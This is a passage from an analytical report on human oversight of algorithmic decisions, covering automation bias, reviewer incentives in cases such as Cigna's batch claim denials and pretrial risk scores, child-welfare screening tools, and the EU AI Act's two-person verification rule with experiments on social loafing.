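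The same group of people can rely on an AI tool both too much and too little. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI tool diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They departed from correct advice more than a third of the time, but still did much worse when the advice was wrong. Telling them to trust the tool less would have helped in some cases and hurt in others.

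Algorithm aversion doesn't make a mandatory reviewer a better safeguard, because rejecting recommendations indiscriminately is no better than approving them all. If an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, a caseworker who reverses a random half of its recommendations corrects about 50 errors and overturns about 450 correct decisions.

### Are people and AI better together?

The EDPS lists the belief that people and machines work better together among the common false assumptions about oversight. The belief is attractive because each should make up for the other's weaknesses: the machine handles routine calculations, and the person handles nuance and unusual cases. In practice, people may trust the machine when it is wrong and distrust it when it is right.

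*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second difference was a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which means the gap between the two averages was 0.23 times the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

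*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer review, found a larger loss. AI agents found the studies, extracted the results and combined them with minimal human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI combinations scored −0.35 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps considerably with the earlier review's, so it doesn't establish that combinations have become worse. If the agents extracted the data correctly, the new result does suggest that the earlier one wasn't peculiar to older studies.

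The average combines gains and losses. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved on both when people were better at the task, but led to losses when the AI was better. The example below uses invented figures to show what this could mean for a benefits office.

| | Caseworker alone | Algorithm alone | Together | Effect of adding the caseworker to the algorithm, per 1,000 claims |
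|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm | 80% right | 70% right | 84% right | 140 more right decisions |
| Strong algorithm | 80% right | 90% right | 86% right | 40 fewer right decisions |

In both cases the caseworker does better with the algorithm than without it, so the office might be wise to buy it. But evaluating a legal duty to add a person requires knowing whether the caseworker improves the algorithm's decisions. With the strong algorithm, the caseworker makes them worse, and comparing the results only with the caseworker's unaided decisions would miss this.

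If the only purpose of laws requiring human oversight were to reduce the number of errors, they would make sense mainly where people are better than the system at the task. But perhaps a system that does worse than people should not be making recommendations at all. As systems improve, the same requirement could start to add errors.

These results are not enough to conclude that lawmakers should drop the requirement. Experiments like these measure average performance, while a law on high-risk systems may be meant more to prevent the worst mistakes. The averages also give little information about what happens in conditions that a system's developers never tested, where a person who knows something about the case could be most valuable.

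The value of oversight also depends on the overseer's role. In most of the experiments described above, a person received advice and then made every decision, so they could change a correct output to a wrong one in any case. An overseer who intervenes only when there is strong evidence of a mistake would make fewer of these changes but would also miss more mistakes. Someone who hears a claimant's side or explains a refusal may be worth having even if accuracy stays the same.

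The research undermines the assumption that adding a competent person cannot make decisions worse. An office that claims its reviewers reduce errors should compare their decisions with those the system would have made alone, as well as those the reviewers would have made without it. The EDPS says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions. The organisation would then have to plan for the errors that its reviewers are likely to approve.

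## Time, workload and authority: what reviewers do in practice

Participants in an experiment usually have time to look at the evidence and face no discipline for disagreeing with an algorithm. A caseworker in a benefits office has a queue of claims and a manager who tracks how many she processes. Her employer can give her formal authority to overrule an algorithm but organise her day so that she hardly ever uses it.

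### Making disagreement expensive

Suppose the caseworker must clear 40 claims in an eight-hour day, which gives her 12 minutes for each. She can approve a recommendation by clicking a button, but to reject one she has to write a justification and get her supervisor's signature, which takes another 30 minutes. If she rejects five recommendations a day, she has only about eight minutes left for each claim. She can then miss her target, read less carefully or reject fewer recommendations, and rejecting fewer is the easiest.

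Overrides can be careless or prejudiced, and a written justification gives a supervisor something to check. But approvals can be careless too, and an employer who asks for reasons only when staff disagree with the system will learn nothing about the cases they approved without opening the file.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for reviewers to defer to the AI. This is an opinion piece that draws on experiments rather than workplace records, but the caseworker's timetable illustrates the point.

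Fear of blame can have the same effect. If she approves a wrong recommendation, she can point to the software, but if she rejects a right one, the mistake is hers alone. Suppose she expects four times as much blame for a wrong rejection as for a wrong approval, and wants only to avoid blame. If *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, she will reject it only when *p* is greater than 4 × (1 − *p*), so she has to be more than 80% sure that it is wrong. If the two mistakes do equal harm, she should reject anything more than 50% likely to be wrong, but she will approve recommendations she thinks are between 50% and 80% likely to be wrong.

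Judges in Kentucky's bail courts were already seeing a score that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial when, in June 2011, they also began to receive recommendations. They received these only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023). In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores, and found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges had been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, that increase would bring the number to between 65 and 70.

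McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the predictions had not changed. One version of Albright's paper suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. Albright observed what judges did and inferred why, so other explanations are possible. A judge might, for example, have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

Public pressure can also push judges to follow harsher recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This would fit with judges protecting themselves, since voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes but rarely about detained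 defendants who would have behaved well if released.

It is unclear whether holding reviewers accountable makes them more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on whether people expect to have to justify their reasoning or only to be held responsible if there is a disaster.

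### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a doctor employed by a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the law puts a human in the loop. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on how these reviews worked at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, using internal records it had examined with The Capitol Forum.

Cigna had a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software compared claims with the list and flagged mismatches, and the company's doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

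One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken her more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, so Cigna can't have expected her to read them. Each month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PXDX cases.

The cost of review largely explains why the doctors did so little of it. Former executives told ProPublica that the ordinary process for a denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. If a proper review cost $200, the company would have lost money on the added denials. Cigna went ahead with the change, which would save money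 only if the doctors did almost no review.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It would not answer further questions. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Two Cigna members have sued the company in California over the practice, according to The Hospitalist.

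Muney also defended the system, saying it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. He may be right about most of them, since ProPublica did not report how many denials were wrong. But any accuracy in the denials came from the list, and the doctors' signatures contributed nothing to it.

Cigna could not learn much from complaints either, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna denied his claim for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, but most people with a bill of a few hundred dollars would have given up and paid.

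### Interviewers at Polish job centres

Polish clerks spent much longer with each person but still had little influence over the result. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used a scoring system to determine what help unemployed people could apply for (GISWatch describes how it worked). Clerks interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, then assigned the person one of three profiles.

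The questions sounded open, but clerks had to choose from fixed answers. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, there were 22 answers to the question about someone's main obstacle to returning to work. If a man had lost his job because he was caring for his father and the last bus home left at four, the clerk had to pick the closest answer. About a third of unemployed people were placed in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed there.

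In a government evaluation in Poland, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said it should change. So staff can doubt a system and still operate it for years. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool used.

The clerks had good reason for their doubts. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. They also found that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. A clerk's agreement with such a system was no evidence that the profile was right.

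### What an override rate can and can't prove

Managers and auditors often want to know how many outputs reviewers reject, because this is easy to count. The table shows why the number means little by itself, using the example of a system that makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Override rate | Wrong decisions fixed | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
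|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 50 wrong decisions | 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides 50 decisions at random | 5% | about 5 | about 45 | about 140 |
| Overrides 200 decisions, 80 of them wrong | 20% | 80 | 120 | 140 |

The reviewers in the second and third rows have the same override rate, but one halves the number of errors and the other increases it by 40%. The reviewer in the last row catches four errors in five but overturns even more correct decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. When there are more than two possible answers, that share must be higher, because a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

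The override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors a reviewer can have corrected. Someone who overrides five decisions in 1,000 can't have corrected more than five errors. If other evidence shows that the system made 100 errors in those decisions, at least 95 got through. Without that evidence, the five overrides might mean that the reviewer wasn't paying attention or that the system made very few errors.

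### Bail judges who overrode often and badly

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites several studies, including one by Megan Stevenson from 2018, in which American judges often overrode pretrial risk scores. Reformers had hoped the scores would reduce the number of people in jail, but De-Arteaga and colleagues report that studies found either no effect or a smaller one than expected, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the scores.

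Some of these overrides increased inequality. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Kentucky, in which Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often.

Researchers can tell whether overrides make decisions more accurate only if they know what would have happened without them. This is difficult for bail because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. Angelova and colleagues worked around this problem using 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

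They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release would do exactly as well as the algorithm on this measure, so she would do worse only if she chose the wrong people.

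Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. The court's rota assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at about the same time and place, so judges saw similar people but released different shares of them. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates and extended the line to 100% to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had been released.

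The judges rejected 18% of the recommendations overall and 54% of those to detain someone. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of people. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher as a result. An auditor who looked only at the rejection rates might have been reassured. The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, but the standard error of 14 percentage points makes that share very uncertain.

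The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Their override rates would not have identified them, because how often judges overrode the algorithm was not significantly related to their skill. The better and worse judges also treated the facts the algorithm used in much the same way.

The better and worse judges differed in how they used other information. The worse judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money. The worse judges also overreacted when an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while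 the better judges' rate barely changed.

All the judges had complete authority to override the algorithm, but they mostly lacked a chance to learn about the defendant. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a report, without speaking to the defendant or any lawyer. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness, but a few lines about someone's illness are a poor basis for predicting whether he will come to court.

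These results depend on treating misconduct as the only thing that matters. The law made it the only consideration in this court, and the findings were similar when the researchers counted only new crimes or weighted offences by their cost to society. A reviewer in a benefits office or a hospital may properly care about several things that the algorithm does not predict, and the same test would then be unfair to her.

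### Child-welfare screeners who caught faulty scores

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses public records about the family to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care or be the subject of another call. If the foster care score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs her supervisor's approval to close it.

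For a time, a software fault caused some records to come back as zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores. In the 11,802 referrals where the worker had a choice, they could then check whether workers had followed the displayed score or responded to the real risk.

The workers did much better than if they had deferred blindly to the tool. When it showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated around 30% of cases if the score was right or too high, but almost 60% if it was too low. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, because the agency went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

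They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. The supervisor's signature evidently didn't stop people from overriding the tool, but more than half of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation. (Some of those families may have needed one anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of all cases.)

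Another reason for caution is that people can be decent at catching single errors but poor at detecting the fault that causes them. The workers corrected for individual wrong scores but apparently didn't realise that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed if it had displayed the data behind each score. The physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI also had difficulty recognising that it was failing.

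The county's workers also disagreed with the tool in ways that affected racial disparities. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
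| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of many more children of both races, which by itself could widen the gap. But the relative difference would also have been larger, at 36% for the tool alone compared with 16% for the workers using it. The workers therefore prevented an increase in disparity that full automation would have caused. Since the gap stayed about the same as before the tool was introduced, this is evidence that people can prevent a tool from making disparities worse, but not that reviewing its output makes people fairer.

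It is also unclear whether their decisions were more accurate. The same researchers first found that the tool alone would have been right 4.5 percentage points more often than the workers. After the county sent them corrected data, they found that the workers were right 2 points more often than the tool. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about accuracy. They point out that an investigation can itself affect whether a child enters foster care, and that the workers were not trying to predict that outcome.

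### A trial in Colorado

Better evidence comes from an experiment with a similar tool in a Colorado county. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly assigned 4,681 children to have their cases decided with or without access to the score. Teams of about five social workers made the decisions between November 2020 and March 2022. They could choose whether to consult the tool, and did so in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

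Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The teams seem to have become better at choosing which families to investigate, since they did not investigate more families overall or simply investigate those with high scores.

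The tool had data on a family's history but not on the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. A high score could therefore prompt a useful question, such as whether anything had changed since the last report. Meeting notes suggest that this happened, since teams with the score were more likely to mention what was new or urgent and who had custody of the child. Almost all the benefit was in complicated cases, including those that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes.

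Grimon and Mills could not test the tool without people, because letting it decide alone was legally and practically impossible. They instead estimated what it would have done, and concluded that people with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done on its own.

### What the better reviewers had

| Reviewers | Information the system lacked | Power to disagree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
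| Cigna's doctors | Patient files, which former staff say they did not open | Unclear | 1.2 seconds per denial on average |
| Bail judges | A few notes in a report | Complete | Hearings under five minutes, with the decision usually made beforehand |
| Allegheny hotline workers | The phone call and the original records | A supervisor had to approve some overrides | Enough to check the records |
| Colorado teams | The new allegation and what colleagues knew | Complete, within state law | At least 15 minutes for about a quarter of cases |

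Independent information seems to have mattered most. The judges had more authority than the Allegheny workers but mostly used it badly. The Allegheny workers could hear a frightened neighbour on the phone and look up a family's real history when the tool had replaced it with zeros. This fits the experiments in which combining people with AI worked best where people were already better at the task than the AI.

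Authority still matters, because knowing that a score is wrong doesn't help if a worker's employer won't let her act on it. But the Allegheny workers managed with less than complete authority. Requiring a supervisor's approval may do little harm if supervisors often give it, but a great deal if asking for it damages someone's career. People also need time to use the information they have. Cigna's doctors presumably could have opened a patient's file, but didn't have time to open 121,000 of them.

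Four workplaces are too few to establish how much each condition contributed. The researchers also measured success differently. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges beat the algorithm, while De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers noticed when its score was miscalculated, which is a much easier test to pass. The Allegheny County hotline workers might look less impressive on the first test.

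De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention that the Allegheny workers had learned to assess cases before the tool existed, so they knew how to make sense of the raw records. Employers may find this advantage hard to preserve. Whether people who joined later would have caught the same mistakes is an open question, as it was for Bainbridge's next generation of plant operators.

Good conditions will not make everyone a good reviewer either. The judges who beat the algorithm had the same reports, powers and short hearings as those who did worse than chance. They were no more experienced, and a law degree made no clear difference. Fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, but that was the only characteristic that clearly distinguished them. A court that wanted more judges like them could not have identified them from their CVs and would have had to measure how their decisions turned out.

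## Whether a second checker helps

A court that can't identify its good reviewers in advance could have two people check every output and hope that one catches what the other misses. The AI Act requires this only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people by features such as their face, voice or gait without their active involvement. Under Article 14(5), users of these systems may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

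ISO/IEC 9868, *Information technology* (2025), an international standard for these systems, gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors for compulsive gamblers, some of whom have put themselves on a list of people to keep out. Suppose the software matches a photograph of a man at the door with someone on the list. If the match is false, the casino might question or turn away an ordinary customer. If the match is true and the casino ignores it, a man who asked to be kept out can gamble away his savings. Article 14(5) requires two employees to confirm the match before a guard approaches him. If one of them rejects it and nobody else confirms it, the man can enter.

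The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a police force can't simply exempt itself. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the rest of Article 14 still applies. Some exemption is practical, since a lone officer at a small border post may have nobody to ask at night. But ISO/IEC note that the organisation searching a watchlist is typically a law enforcement authority. If many countries use the exemption, casinos could have to follow the rule while the police, whose mistakes can get someone detained, act on one person's check.

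### What "separately" has to mean

The Act doesn't define "separately". On the weakest reading, the casino needs only two log-ins and two clicks. One employee could compare the photographs, click "match" and call over a colleague, who sees the tick on the screen and adds his own. The casino would then have two confirmations but arguably only one verification, because the colleague may have checked only that the first employee had clicked.

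For the word to add anything, each employee must compare the photographs personally. The surest way to do this is to hide each employee's answer until both have answered. A court might accept something less strict, such as letting them see each other's decisions as long as both examine the photographs. The second employee could then go along with the first whenever he is unsure, which is when a second opinion matters most.

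Two people can work separately and still make the same mistakes. Engineers often estimate the chance that a component and its backup will both fail by multiplying their individual chances of failure. If each of two pumps fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred, but only if whatever breaks the first pump has no effect on the second. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) points out that people who know about each other violate this assumption.

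The casino's employees might tend to make the same mistakes even if they had never met, because they look at the same photographs. The software produces a false match when someone on the list closely resembles the visitor, so it tends to select pairs of faces that people also find hard to tell apart. Poor photographs can make this worse. ISO/IEC 9868 warns that images of people who are not posing can be of lower quality, and the system can't ask them to look at the camera again.

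### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and a careful employee fails to reject 20 of them. The casino adds a second employee who is just as careful. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of the 20 that the first missed, and only 4 remain. If they find the same faces confusing, the second might miss 60% of those 20, leaving 12, which is still clearly better than the 20 that one employee would miss.

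Sharing the work may also make both checkers less careful. If each now misses 40 of the 100 false matches, and he still misses 60% of the ones she missed, 24 get through. The casino would then wrongly stop more customers with two paid checkers than it did with one.

| Who checks | False matches each person misses | Share of the first person's misses that the second also misses | False matches that get through, out of 100 |
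|---|---|---|---|
| One careful employee | 20% | – | 20 |
| Two careful employees, independent mistakes | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Two careful employees, similar mistakes | 20% | 60% | 12 |
| Two less careful employees, similar mistakes | 40% | 60% | 24 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much carelessness the casino can tolerate. With a 60% overlap in their misses, two people together miss fewer false matches than one careful person, who misses 20%, as long as each misses fewer than a third (0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2).

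A second checker also blocks some correct matches, because one rejection is enough to prevent action. If each employee wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, independently of the other, the pair blocks 19 in 100 instead of 10 (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). If they tend to doubt the same photographs, the pair blocks fewer. For example, it would block 14 in 100 if 60% of the true matches that each employee rejects are also rejected by the other.

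Whether the extra missed matches are acceptable depends on what the system is for. At the casino, nine more gamblers in every 100 get in, which is bad but perhaps no worse than accusing 16 more ordinary customers. In a search for a missing child, another use that ISO/IEC 9868 mentions, discarding almost a fifth of the correct matches could be far worse than briefly approaching the wrong family. This is a better argument for exempting some police work than the time a second officer would spend.

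The casino could also reduce wrongful stops by having the software report only closer matches. In an illustration in ISO/IEC 9868, raising the required similarity score by 10 points cuts the expected rate of false matches to a tenth. Adding a second employee in the example above cuts the number of false matches that get through to a fifth at best, and to three-fifths if the two employees make similar mistakes. However, a stricter threshold also loses true matches. The remaining false matches would probably involve people who look more alike, so employees would miss a larger share of them. The Act requires the second person whatever the threshold is, but a casino that wants to protect its customers should still find out which change helps more.

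### Why people do less when they share a task

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. Psychologists have found it in physical and mental work. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

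The casino employee may make less effort when a colleague also checks the matches, even if she isn't lazy. If she works alone and pays full attention, she prevents 80 wrongful stops in every 100 false matches. If a careful colleague already rejects 80 of them, her full attention prevents only 16 more, assuming their mistakes are independent. She therefore has less reason to study a face for another 30 seconds when other work is waiting.

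In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) summarise the conditions under which people loaf more: when nobody can identify or evaluate their contribution, when they see little value in the task, when a colleague performs well, and when team members duplicate one another's work. A two-person rule duplicates work by design, and Article 14(5) requires the colleague to be competent. An employer can't remove those two conditions without abandoning the rule, but it can make each person's contribution visible.

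There were also reasons to expect a partner to help. People often do simple, well-practised tasks better when others are present, and they may try to outdo a colleague if someone is tracking their performance. Researchers therefore had to test what happens when two people oversee a machine.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. Skitka's NASA report gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment, in which 144 students used a simple flight simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to events, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

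On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. Explaining these errors to them beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

This is weaker evidence against two-person checks than it might seem. The "co-pilot" was distracted by 75 multiplication problems while monitoring, and had to speak up to change anything because only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey add that nobody measured how closely each student watched the instruments, so the experiment can't show whether the pairs loafed or watched carefully and missed the same things.

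Later experiments recorded participants' checks. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, gave people several tasks at once, including monitoring an automated process. According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, participants who thought a partner was monitoring the same process checked it significantly less and were more likely to overlook its failures. But those working alone checked almost everything, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a pair would do better than one person.

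Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether a second checker helps by having 36 people work in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and checked an automated system's diagnoses by opening the underlying data. Some did everything alone. Others shared the checking with a partner at the next workstation, whose screen they couldn't see, and knew that the researchers would evaluate only the team's result.

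| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Person sharing the task | 85 | 59% |
| Pair together (either partner checked) | 125 | 87% |

The second row clearly shows the loafing. The researchers also concluded that two people were no more reliable than one, which goes beyond the evidence. The pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, while people working alone left 32. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a real and worthwhile improvement of that size. If both partners had checked as often as someone working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. So loafing seems to have roughly halved the gain from adding a second person.

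More worryingly, the pairs' advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the 48 minutes. They were ahead in the first eight minutes, but people working alone then began to check more, while those with partners checked slightly less. A casino that tests its two-person procedure for an afternoon could see a benefit that doesn't last until the end of the month.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured people's effort rather than how many errors they caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person.

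Loafing by itself may not explain that last result. If someone working alone caught 80% of failures, a partner who found 25% fewer would catch 60%, and two such partners working independently would together catch 84%. Such a pair should catch more than a single person unless that person catches over about 89% of failures. Either the people working alone caught nearly everything, or the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the pairs' advantage was too small to detect.

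The most encouraging finding was that the loafing largely disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. Each partner then monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pair had an advantage over a single person. The employer only needs to make a credible promise to tell people how they did, which requires no new technology or extra staff.

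A casino might not get the same results. Participants in the control-room experiment had other tasks to put their effort into, whereas an employee who only compares faces has less reason to neglect the comparison. But he will do it for months rather than an hour, with no researcher in the building. *Lean back or lean in?* points out that people in laboratories assume someone is observing them, so loafing may be worse in ordinary workplaces.

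### When the first checker is a machine

Before either employee sees the visitor's face, the software has compared it with the list. Each employee may therefore make less effort because they rely on the software as well as on their colleague.

*Lean back or lean in?* tested this with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. One group was led to believe, falsely, that a robot arm called Panda had already inspected their boards and marked the defects it found. The other group searched the same images without marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images but left out five defects in the last 80.

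Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and those who worked after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and spent the same time searching. The researchers suggest that students working with the robot looked at the defects with less attention. If so, an auditor who relies on logs could miss the problem, because the casino's records might show that both employees opened both photographs for 11 seconds even if one of them wasn't paying attention.

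The difference could instead be a low-prevalence effect, in which people overlook targets more often when they are rare. By the last block, the students working alone had been finding unmarked defects for an hour or more, while the others had not seen any that the robot had missed. This effect would have appeared without any feeling of being in a team. The statistical evidence is also thin. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people who filled gift bags alongside a robot performed no worse than they did alone.

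A second check can be worth having even if the checker loafs a little. The robot supposedly marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the distracted students left its correct marks in place, together they found about 94, or 98%, while people working alone found around 80%. But the researchers chose which defects the robot would miss, so there was no reason for them to be especially hard for people to see. A real inspection system would probably miss the faint cracks that people also miss, and the students would then have added less.

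Counting the face recognition system, the second employee at the casino is the third checker. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, two or three people did better than one, but larger crews did worse. The 15% is only an assumption, and Sagan was not writing about face recognition. Still, a casino that responds to a wrongful stop by adding a third and a fourth signature might make another wrongful stop more likely.

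### Blind answers, individual feedback and tie-breaks

Hiding the first checker's answer from the second should help most when the first is usually right. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less over time and missed more defects than people working alone. An employer might well pair a new recruit with its most experienced reviewer to be safe, but this would give the recruit a strong reason to check less.

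The same thing can happen on a hospital ward. Suppose a nurse calculates a dose, draws it up and asks a colleague, "That's five millilitres, isn't it?" The colleague can easily see that the syringe contains five millilitres, but may never notice that the prescription calls for half that. If he works out the dose from the prescription before hearing her answer, he may well catch the mistake. This takes longer, so staff on a busy ward will be tempted to skip the separate calculation and record that it was done.

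In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who made up their minds before seeing an AI's answer did no better than the others. That is a reason for caution about blind judgement, but those physicians still had to decide whether to trust themselves or the AI. Under a two-person rule, a blind reviewer doesn't have to make that choice, because any disagreement blocks the match or goes to someone else.

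Blind reviewers may still be misled by the same evidence. The casino could give the second employee a different camera frame or a different photograph of the person on the list, so that one bad angle doesn't fool them both. It could also hide the software's similarity score from both employees, since a score that sways one will probably sway the other. These measures address the mistakes the employees have in common, while promising them individual feedback would do little about those mistakes.

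In an experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports more encouraging results for feedback. Together, the two results suggest that just stating in a job description that someone is responsible won't achieve much.

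The casino also has to know the right answers to give employees feedback. Like the benefits office, it would mostly hear about one kind of mistake. A customer stopped over a false match complains and shows his passport, but a gambler whose correct match was rejected by an employee goes inside and says nothing. Employees could therefore learn to reject matches too readily. Test photographs with known answers would correct for this.

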